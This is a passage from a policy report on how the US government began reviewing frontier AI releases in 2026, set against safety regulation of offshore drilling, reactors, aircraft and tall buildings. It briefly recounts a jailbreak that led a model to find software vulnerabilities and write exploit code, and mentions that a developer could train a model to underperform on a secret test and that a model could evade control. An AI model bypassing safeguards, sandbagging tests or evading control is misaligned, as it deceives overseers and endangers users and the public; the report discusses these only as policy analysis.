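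The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may then let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. Developers and officials choose the partners together. The order states that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

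The order therefore sets a threshold for examining a model but not for releasing it. The NSA's test measures what a model can do, and the order does not specify what should happen if officials object to the results.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive work. Three days later, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

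The directive was an export control. Under American law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even when the foreigner is in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often used this power to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

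Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government could not recall.

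If Anthropic is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government did not publish its reasons. Officials may have worried more about what else the same weakness might allow than about that one demonstration.

The two sides settled the matter with a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement in a letter on 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

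### OpenAI waits for a green light

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It wrote in its announcement that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that officials saw a list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), however, reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend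 computer systems.

On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public launch followed two days later. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

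The government's role soon extended to two early-access programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a July CNBC report that officials were dictating which organisations could join. Until then, the companies had chosen the participants.

### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The executive order classifies the cyber test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next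 day that only participating companies would see the framework.

The government has good reason to keep the test secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on it and a hostile government could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. It seems to have less reason to keep the public from knowing how long a review takes or how a company can dispute the result.

Secrecy also favours large companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that firms left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported complaints from smaller developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, added that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition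 from left and right wanted the framework published. This does not show regulatory capture, and the White House said it was talking to many more companies than the three that had seen the draft. But those three could suggest changes that suited them without objections from smaller rivals, who had not seen the terms.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

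### Is it voluntary?

The White House calls participation voluntary, and the executive order supports that description. No company is legally required to submit a model for review, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after a request, not an order.

Critics reply that companies cannot safely refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October analysis, and the Center is a liberal think tank that distrusts the president for many other reasons. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

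Conner goes too far in suggesting that the administration punished a company for refusing its requests. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. The controls followed a specific report about a jailbreak, and the framework did not exist yet. But Anthropic's cooperation makes the pressure on other developers stronger, because if cooperating did not protect Anthropic, a careful company would want explicit clearance before launching anything.

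OpenAI's explanation also supports the critics. It wrote that it had accepted the limits because they were the strongest path to wider availability, which suggests that it expected more trouble if it refused. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days and Anthropic's suspension lasted 18. If a day of limited preview harms a company half as much as a day of suspension, refusing the request makes sense only when the company puts the chance of being shut down below about 36 per cent. Few executives would have felt sure of that in late June, when Anthropic's models were still offline.

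The government was therefore approving some releases in practice, though not under any licensing law. The critics' description would be weaker if a company refused a request and launched without consequences, but no company is known to have tried this.

### Compared with a reactor licence

The NRC's licensing of reactors has plenty of faults, but it shows what an approval regime normally includes:

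| Feature | NRC reactor licence | AI releases since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criterion | "Adequate protection", which is vague, plus numerical guidelines for changes | None; the cyber test and its threshold are classified |
| Technical reviewer | NRC's own staff | NSA and CAISI |
| Reasons | Staff record them, and many are public | None published |
| Appeal | Federal courts | None known; companies negotiate |
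| Who is responsible | Five commissioners | Commerce Secretary for the export controls; nobody named for GPT-5.6 |

The AI arrangement is strongest on technical review. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and CAISI had tested Anthropic's safeguards directly. But outsiders may see less of that work in future. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration carried out the order.

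The worst failing of these controls is that companies cannot appeal. The executive order creates no rights that companies can enforce in court, and the 2018 export control law excludes most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review. Anthropic thought the June directive was a misunderstanding, but had to persuade the same government that had issued it.

It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. OpenAI said that "US government leadership" had cleared GPT-5.6. If the model later helped someone attack a hospital, the company could point to that clearance, and the government could reply that the process was voluntary. After Fukushima, Japan's power companies and their regulator could blame each other in a similar way.

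The government also examined only part of the residual risk. The NSA's test covers cyber abilities, and the June controls concerned cyber misuse, so approval does not mean that officials have accepted the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers still accept those risks themselves. They also accept the risks of using a powerful model internally, as Anthropic does with Model 2, because the order ties early access to a planned release and internal use does not trigger the 30-day review.

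### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a different approach in H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, licensed private organisations would judge whether the biggest developers manage catastrophic risk adequately, and the government would intervene directly only in an emergency. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

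The idea resembles the "regulatory market" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments can't hire enough experts or write rules quickly enough to keep up with AI, and that private regulators could pay better and change their methods faster. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, license the private regulators, and require each developer to buy oversight from one of them. Competition would encourage regulators to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

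The bill's duties depend on a developer's size. All frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, must publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier.

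If a company's framework promises to test whether every model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks whether the company ran the tests, and the verifier assesses whether the tests and safeguards are good enough. The verifier must report at least every six months, and its work includes models that the company uses only internally.

A verifier can recommend corrections but cannot veto a release. The developer must reply to the recommendations within 14 days, and the verifier then has a week to give its opinion of the reply. The bill leaves later regulations to specify when a correction becomes compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Otherwise, the developer still accepts the residual risk itself, though it receives better-informed criticism than it does now.

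### A generous test

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve new help with a dangerous weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

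The bill's test is looser than it sounds. For example, a hypothetical model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. A $100 million safeguard would halve that risk. The model would pass the bill's test without the safeguard because its benefits exceed the expected loss. Britain's ALARP test would require the developer to add the safeguard, since it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm for $100 million. Optimistic forecasts of a model's benefits also make the bill's test easier to pass, and nobody can check those forecasts before release.

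Coverage could also shrink. The Commerce Department can raise the computing and spending thresholds but cannot lower them, so if dangerous models become cheaper to train, more of them will come from companies that don't need a verifier.

### Who hires the verifier

The developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it, creating a conflict of interest similar to those of Boeing's authorised representatives and Britain's offshore verifiers. The market would also be small. If five companies needed a verifier and three organisations competed for the work, one with two clients would lose half its income if either left. In Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more honestly in an experiment that stopped factories from choosing and paying them and made other changes to the audit system.

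Under the bill, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence, and must disclose its funding. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the wording first. The Commerce Department can order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. It must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent.

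These safeguards are better than those in the FAA's delegation to Boeing, but they leave gaps. The bill bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the audit's result, and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, whose judgements matter more, to the Commerce Department. It also still lets developers choose their own verifiers, although the government could assign them and pay them from an industry levy.

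The threat of losing a licence may not deter a lax verifier for long. If it approved a company with a 1 per cent annual chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. Hadfield and Clark's design depends on the government measuring outcomes, which is feasible for car crashes but much harder for rare disasters. The Commerce Department would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work to catch a lax one, so it would need many of the experts that the design was supposed to save it from hiring.

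Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception covers death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because no insurer would cover a small organisation for a trillion-dollar loss. But the verifier would then judge the evidence with almost no liability for the harm, and would mainly risk losing its licence.

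### Emergency powers

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days unless renewed. The Secretary would have to publish the final order and the reasons for it, with some redactions, and the developer could then challenge it in federal court.

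This is a great improvement on the June directive, but it might not have helped Anthropic much. Except on constitutional grounds, a court could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, and the June suspension lasted only 18 days.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could perhaps avoid this limit by citing a smaller danger. For example, a jailbreak that threatened $200 million of damage would not count as catastrophic, so officials might still use export controls to restrict the model, with none of the bill's protections.

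The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, which would displace much of what California and New York now require. State attorneys general could enforce many of the federal duties instead. But the first report under the federal system could take about two years, even if licensing itself took no time. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the biggest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could take another six months.

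### For and against a licence

A licensing law would go further than the FRONTIER Act by requiring government approval before release. One argument for it is that the government already controls some releases and would do so more fairly under a statute. Anthropic wrote, on the day it received the directive, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an interest in such a law because it can handle the paperwork more easily than a start-up can, but it was also objecting to an actual decision that met none of those conditions.

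Licensing could also prevent harm that a verifier would only report. A company may release several models in the six months between reports, and an emergency order could not recall copies that the public had already downloaded.

The best argument against licensing is the power it would give to politicians. Conner imagines an administration that gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a model that competes with one in which the president's family has invested. A statute that required published reasons and let companies challenge decisions in court would make such abuses harder to get away with, but an agency could still hurt a company by delaying a decision. Conner wants Congress to give the president only a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

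Delay can also make people less safe. If an attacker can already use a foreign or openly available model, holding back a better American one mainly hurts the people trying to fix the weaknesses. Anthropic's tests with Kimi K2.7 suggest this was true of the June jailbreak. It is less true when a new model can do something no other model can, which is when a licence would be most useful.

Congress would also have to decide what a developer must prove. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that the standard behind the June directive would essentially halt new releases if the government applied it to everyone. Anthropic is drafting an alternative with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.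 This could become a usable criterion for cyber misuse, although the companies writing the first draft would themselves have to meet it.

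## What the cases share, where they differ and what has been measured

In most of these cases, the party that accepted the risk lacked a fact that someone else already had. The table shows who made each decision in practice, which was not always the party supposed to make it under the law.

| Case | Set the criterion | Judged the evidence | Accepted the risk | What the regulator did not know | What went wrong |
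|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Government, in detailed rules | Government inspectors and private surveyors | Occidental | Staff often ignored the permit system | A fire killed 167 men |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | NRC | NRC staff, relying on the owner's inspections | NRC and the owner, by agreeing a date | Acid had eaten a hole in the reactor head | The reactor ran with only a thin lining under the hole |
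| Nimrod, 2006 | Ministry of Defence | Manufacturers under contract | Ministry officials | There was no outside regulator | A fire killed 14 people |
| Montara, 2009 | Legislature, as "good oilfield practice" | PTTEP, then one official | PTTEP, with the official's approval | The cement had failed and both caps were off | The well leaked for ten weeks |
| Macondo, 2010 | MMS, with large gaps | BP; MMS for the plug's depth | BP | BP's final plan and the cement test results | 11 people died and the well spilled over four million barrels |
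| Fukushima, 2011 | NSC | TEPCO, with little checking by NISA | TEPCO | It did know that a tsunami could cut off all power | Three reactors melted down |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | FAA | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | FAA | A test pilot's slow reaction and, in two offices, the redesign of MCAS | Two crashes killed 346 people |
| Osprey, 2023 | Department of Defense | Bell and the programme office | Apparently nobody until 2024 | There was no outside regulator | A broken gear led to a crash that killed eight people |
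| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some review by METR | Anthropic | There was no approving regulator, and Anthropic itself missed the fault | Bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges |
| US AI releases, 2026 | NSA, in secret | NSA and CAISI | Government for cyber misuse, developers for the rest | Officials have not said | An 18-day suspension with no appeal |

The missing facts were not especially hard to understand. A test pilot, a cement laboratory, some mechanics and a group of gear engineers had them, but usually nobody made sure they reached the person deciding. This is a problem for self-acceptance, which relies on the operator's knowledge, because employees can know things that their managers do not. Regulator approval doesn't solve the problem, since a regulator is further from the test pilot than the chief engineer is. Fukushima is the exception, because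 TEPCO's managers and NISA both knew enough to act. A firm deadline would probably have helped more there than another report.

In three cases the danger grew after somebody approved a plan. Boeing made MCAS more powerful, PTTEP removed the remaining cap from its well, and BP rewrote its procedure for plugging its well. Under either model, a government can require companies to seek approval again before making such changes.

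The cases differ most in whether anyone had to decide to accept the risk. One named official accepts each British offshore safety case, but nobody clearly accepted the risk of a second MAX crash. Three commanders signed for the Osprey's gears in December 2024, though apparently nobody had before that year. Both regulators and operators have therefore identified the person responsible in some cases but not in others. In the AI cases, the company writes its own criterion or the government keeps it secret, whereas the older industries' criteria were public even when they were vague.

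### Why inquiries cannot rank the models

Much of this evidence comes from accident inquiries, which examine only failures. Suppose regulators approve the residual risk at 1,000 plants, operators accept it themselves at another 100, and each group has two disasters. Inquiries would produce two damning reports on each group. A reader might conclude that the two arrangements were equally bad, although the disaster rate was ten times as high where operators accepted the risk themselves.

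Investigators who examine any large organisation closely will find overworked inspectors, unread documents and managers who worry about the schedule, whether or not it has had an accident. If most plants that never had an accident share these faults, the faults explain less about accidents than they seem to. HSE's inspections of about 100 British installations in the 2000s resembled an inquiry held without a disaster, and they found poor maintenance on many platforms that had not had a fire.

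Inquiries also tend to find fault with whichever body made the final decision, and the reforms that follow give that decision to another body. After Piper Alpha, Britain gave operators more responsibility because government inspection had failed. After the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, it gave a regulator more power over tall buildings because builders and those who checked their work had failed. Together, these reforms are poor evidence for either model, though each may have suited its industry.

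The timing of disasters can also mislead, because a country that adopted almost any new system in 1990 could have credited it with the two fairly quiet decades that followed. The US National Academies' scientific review *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) lists five offshore disasters up to 1989 and then none until Montara, 20 years later. The list is incomplete, since it omits the deaths of 22 people during the evacuation of a Mexican platform in 2007.

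Inquiries remain the best source on how a failure happened, because they can often compel people to hand over evidence. Accident statistics would not have shown, for example, that a Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to react. But comparing the models requires counting what happened at places that did not fail, which a few researchers and regulators have tried to do.

### Deaths in American and European waters

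The best-known comparison is in the National Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), another chapter of its report on Macondo. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The Commission attributed the difference to culture and regulation, not to the nature of the business. At the time, Europe mostly used goal-setting regimes, while the United States relied on fixed rules.

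Estimates of the safety gap between American and European work vary by source. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* (2011), European work was nearly four times safer by producers' figures and five times safer by drilling contractors' figures. Regulators' figures, which covered only 2007 to 2009, put the American death rate at eight times the European rate.

The trade journal also noted that platforms in the Gulf of Mexico are smaller and more numerous, so workers transfer between them far more often and boat traffic is heavier. More recent figures from the International Regulators' Forum (2025), a group of offshore safety regulators, support this. In 2023 the average British installation accounted for about 141,000 working hours and the average American one for about 44,000. Because transfers are dangerous under any regime, a country with many small platforms faces more risk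 from them.

The National Academies found that American companies also reported their working hours inconsistently or incompletely before 2010. If a quarter of the hours were missing, the death rate would look a third too high, which could explain only part of the fourfold difference.

Errors in counting deaths can have the opposite effect. The American offshore safety agency leaves out deaths in state waters, deaths on the way to a platform and deaths that it judges unrelated to work, according to Southerly's *Offshore oil and gas worker fatalities are underreported by federal safety agency* (2021). When a lift boat capsized in April 2021 on its way to an oil lease, six men died and seven went missing, and the agency counted none of them. The radio station WWNO found that nearly half of the 83 known worker deaths in the Gulf from 2005 to 2019 fell outside the agency's criteria, according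 to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. In Britain, HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) also excludes vessels in transit and helicopter flights to and from platforms.

According to the Forum's figures, the gap has since almost closed. In 2021 Britain had no deaths in 43.5 million hours and the United States had two in 62.7 million. In 2023 Britain had one death in 43.9 million hours and the United States had none in 72.4 million. Over the two years combined, the rate was 1.1 deaths per 100 million hours in Britain and 1.5 in the United States.

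The data for 2022 list one American death and leave out four people who died when a helicopter crashed on a platform's landing deck. The American total for the three years is therefore three, or seven if those four are counted. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy calls the omission an error, although it had earlier quoted the Forum's guidelines as excluding such flights.

International comparisons of injuries are no more reliable. *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* (Vinnem, 2023) found that Norway had by far the lowest death rate among countries that reported any deaths, but also the highest rate of severe injuries. Norway may define severe injuries more broadly or report them more completely.

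The old fourfold gap is probably too large to be explained by differences in counting alone, and it is reasonable evidence that European operators protected their workers better from everyday dangers in those years. It does not show that they were better at preventing disasters, because the figures stop before Macondo and cover years in which neither region had a disaster on that scale. HSE recorded four deaths on British installations in the ten years to 2021, and at that rate it would take more than 400 years to equal the death toll of Piper Alpha.

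### British oil and gas leaks

Leaks are a better guide to the danger that safety cases are meant to control, because a fire like Piper Alpha's starts with one. HSE grades each leak by how much fire or explosion it could cause:

| Period | Major | Significant | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 13 | 139 | 66 |
| 2001/02 | 4 | 109 | 128 |
| 2012 | 8 | 39 | 58 |
| 2021 | 1 | 15 | 53 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | 48 |

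The early figures come from HSE's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003), and the 2012 and 2021 figures come from its later statistics. The industry body OEUK (2026) published the unvalidated figures for 2025. The total number of major and significant leaks fell from 152 to 19, which is a large improvement even if some of the numbers are wrong.

Some of the fall happened because Britain now produces much less oil and gas. Operators also became better at preventing the most serious leaks. HSE publishes a rate for each million barrels of daily output, counting gas as its equivalent in oil. That rate was 67 in both 2012 and 2021, but the 2021 rate includes 22 leaks of substances such as diesel and helicopter fuel, and HSE listed none of these for 2012. For major and significant leaks of the kinds listed for 2012, the rate fell from about 30 to 12.

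It is much less clear that safety cases reduced the leaks. HSE's records begin in October 1992, the year the safety case regulations appeared, so nobody can compare leaks before and after. Around 2000, HSE and the industry began a campaign to halve serious leaks by 2004, and inspectors concentrated on the worst platforms. Major and significant leaks fell by 19 per cent in the campaign's first two years. Safety cases had existed for several years by then, so the extra attention probably caused some of the fall.

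Reporting has changed as well. When reported minor leaks rose from 95 in 1999/2000 to 145 the next year, HSE suspected that companies had become better at reporting them. Reported numbers may now be too low. HSE's *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee* (2025), the minutes of a May 2025 meeting, records that some operators had failed to report leaks correctly. HSE thought performance was getting worse or had at best levelled off. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists the first major leak since at least 2023, a release of 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil in February 2026 on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

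### Inspections chosen at random

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. If they visit the most dangerous workplaces, inspected firms will have more injuries than others even if the visits help. If they visit after an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall the next year even if the visits have no effect. AISP, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, warned in 2014 that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms can be highly inaccurate.

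California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which solved this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, wages or sales.

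This study is the most convincing evidence that outside challenge can reduce harm at a tolerable cost. The employers had already accepted their own risks and were operating without prior approval when the inspectors arrived. The study therefore supports making uninvited regulator inspections part of self-acceptance.

The study does not test whether approving a workplace before it opens would have worked better or worse. The injuries were also common, and inspectors can often see their causes, such as a saw without a guard, but an inspector on the Deepwater Horizon could not have seen the cement at the bottom of the well.

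### Laws that require a plan

Several American states require factories to write plans for reducing their toxic pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) calls this management-based regulation, because the government sets neither the method nor the result. An offshore safety case works partly the same way, although British law also sets a goal, which is to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

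Bennear found that factories under these laws reduced their reported releases of toxic chemicals more than factories elsewhere did. Writing a plan can apparently make a firm notice savings or dangers it had overlooked. A review by the consultancy Vectra found much the same about offshore safety cases.

But the release figures are the firms' own estimates. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University paper on similar plans, points out that closer monitoring can push reported pollution up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A firm that has just promised to pollute less has a reason to underestimate its releases. States also chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may also have been pressuring polluters in other ways.

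A factory with a plan to cut waste can measure its waste every month and see whether the plan is working. But an operator that plans to cut its chance of an explosion from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000 will almost certainly see no explosion whether or not the plan works, so a bad plan could go unnoticed for decades.

### Who pays the auditor

Boeing's authorised representatives, Britain's offshore verifiers and the consultants who wrote military safety cases all depended on the organisations whose work they judged. The clearest measurement of the effects of such dependence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

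Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. They also sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and later rewarded auditors for accuracy. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. This reduction shows that the false reports had allowed factories to pollute more.

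The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which had the most effect. Paying auditors centrally might achieve little if nobody repeated their measurements. Gujarat's auditors may also have been unusually corrupt, and a well-known engineering firm has more reputation to lose than they did.

Even so, this is strong evidence against letting a company hire its own assessor without further checks. The proposed FRONTIER Act would copy only half of the experiment, because officials could have a verifier's findings checked, but AI developers would still choose the verifier.

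### What approval costs

These studies contain little about the harm caused by making people wait for permission. That harm is unusually clear in Britain's new system for tall buildings, because the regulator publishes its figures every few weeks.

On 14 June 2017 a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. The fire spread up the outside through combustible cladding that contractors had added during a recent refurbishment. The local council's inspectors had certified the finished work. An official review by the engineer Judith Hackitt criticised the whole regulatory system, including developers' freedom to choose who checked their buildings. Parliament responded by creating the Building Safety Regulator.

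Since 2023, developers in England have needed this regulator's approval before they start to build residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. This mandatory checkpoint is known as gateway 2, and *Latest building control approval application data* (2026), from the construction data firm BCIS, calls it a "stop/go point". The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks on a new building and within eight on work to an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer.

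In August 2025 the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, and the regulator approved 39 per cent of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). The regulator then set up a new unit to replace the teams that had handled these cases. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the median was 20 weeks and the regulator approved 40 of 42 applications, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). Internal refurbishments, which made up more than half of all decisions, still took a median of 30 weeks, nearly four times the legal limit.

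Delay can also leave people in danger, because some applications are to remove unsafe cladding from occupied blocks. Over the same 12 weeks, the regulator approved this work for 9,956 homes, with a median decision time of 32 weeks. If every home had waited the median time, the 24 weeks beyond the legal limit would add up to about 4,600 home-years with unsafe cladding. Some owners would have started late anyway, and some blocks have fire patrols in the meantime. But a regulator that postpones a repair accepts the risk of leaving the hazard in place, as the FAA did while it waited for Boeing's software.

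The rise in the approval rate from 39 per cent to 95 per cent in 15 months could mean that developers now submit better designs, that the regulator has stopped rejecting sound designs over paperwork, or that it has become less strict under pressure to get homes built. The regulator says that well-prepared applications move about 50 per cent faster, so better preparation is plausibly at least part of the explanation. It does not publish how often it made developers change a design before approving it, which would be the best evidence of whether the review is worth having.

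The rate also leaves out many failed applications. FIS (2026), a trade body for firms that fit out interiors, reported that the regulator approved 82 per cent of the 340 applications it decided between May and August. Another 300 were invalid or withdrawn. With those included, the approval rate was only about 44 per cent. Most of the 300 were for internal refurbishments, so many applicants for fairly small jobs apparently did not understand what the regulator wanted.

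Nobody can yet measure the benefit of the gateway system. By November 2026, no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached the final check before people move in. Fires as deadly as Grenfell are so rare that even decades of data may not show how many the system prevented.

### From common accidents to rare ones

Random assignment works well for injuries because they are common, but disasters are too rare for it to work. Suppose a British platform has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, and a new regime would halve it. Researchers apply the regime to a random half of the country's 311 installations. To be reasonably confident of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 70 disasters, which would take roughly 3,000 years to occur.

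Researchers therefore have to measure something else, and injuries are a poor substitute. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. During that decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and the National Commission notes that BP's drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent before Macondo. A company can become very good at preventing falls while its pipes corrode, so the gap between American and European death rates is weak evidence about blowouts, reactor accidents or AI catastrophes.

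Near misses are a better measure, though still hard to interpret. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, counted 34 incidents with the potential for a major accident in 2025, and the number has been stable since 2013. If one in 1,000 became a disaster, Norway would have a disaster about every 29 years; if one in 10,000 did, about every 290 years. The count can show whether operators are getting better at avoiding the early stages of an accident, but the overall risk depends on how well the remaining safeguards work. British platforms had 147 major leaks between 1992 and 2002, and none of the leaks ignited.

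Surveys of safety culture have a similar weakness. Five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, reviewers hired by Transocean found the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, but also found that 46 per cent of the crew surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger. The figure may be nearly as high on rigs that have never had an accident, so it may look like an obvious warning only in hindsight.

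The 9 per cent fall in injuries from California's inspections doesn't transfer to disasters either, and the effect on disasters could be much larger or close to zero. The reason inspections work probably does transfer. A visitor notices faults that people on site have got used to or stopped fixing, and disasters often involve such faults too. In 2021 HSE's inspectors rated offshore operators poor or worse on 26 per cent of the topics they examined, even though every installation had an accepted safety case. HSE deliberately visits weaker operators more often, so the average platform was probably better than that. An inspector can check whether a shut-off valve closes in time or whether an AI company's filters are running without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

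The Gujarat findings carry over best to high-risk industries, because an auditor who depends on a client has the same reason to please it whether checking smoke or a reactor, and has that reason long before any accident. Governments could also repeat the experiment in these industries without waiting for a disaster. They could give the same safety case, or the same AI model, to one reviewer the company chose and one it did not, and compare the results.

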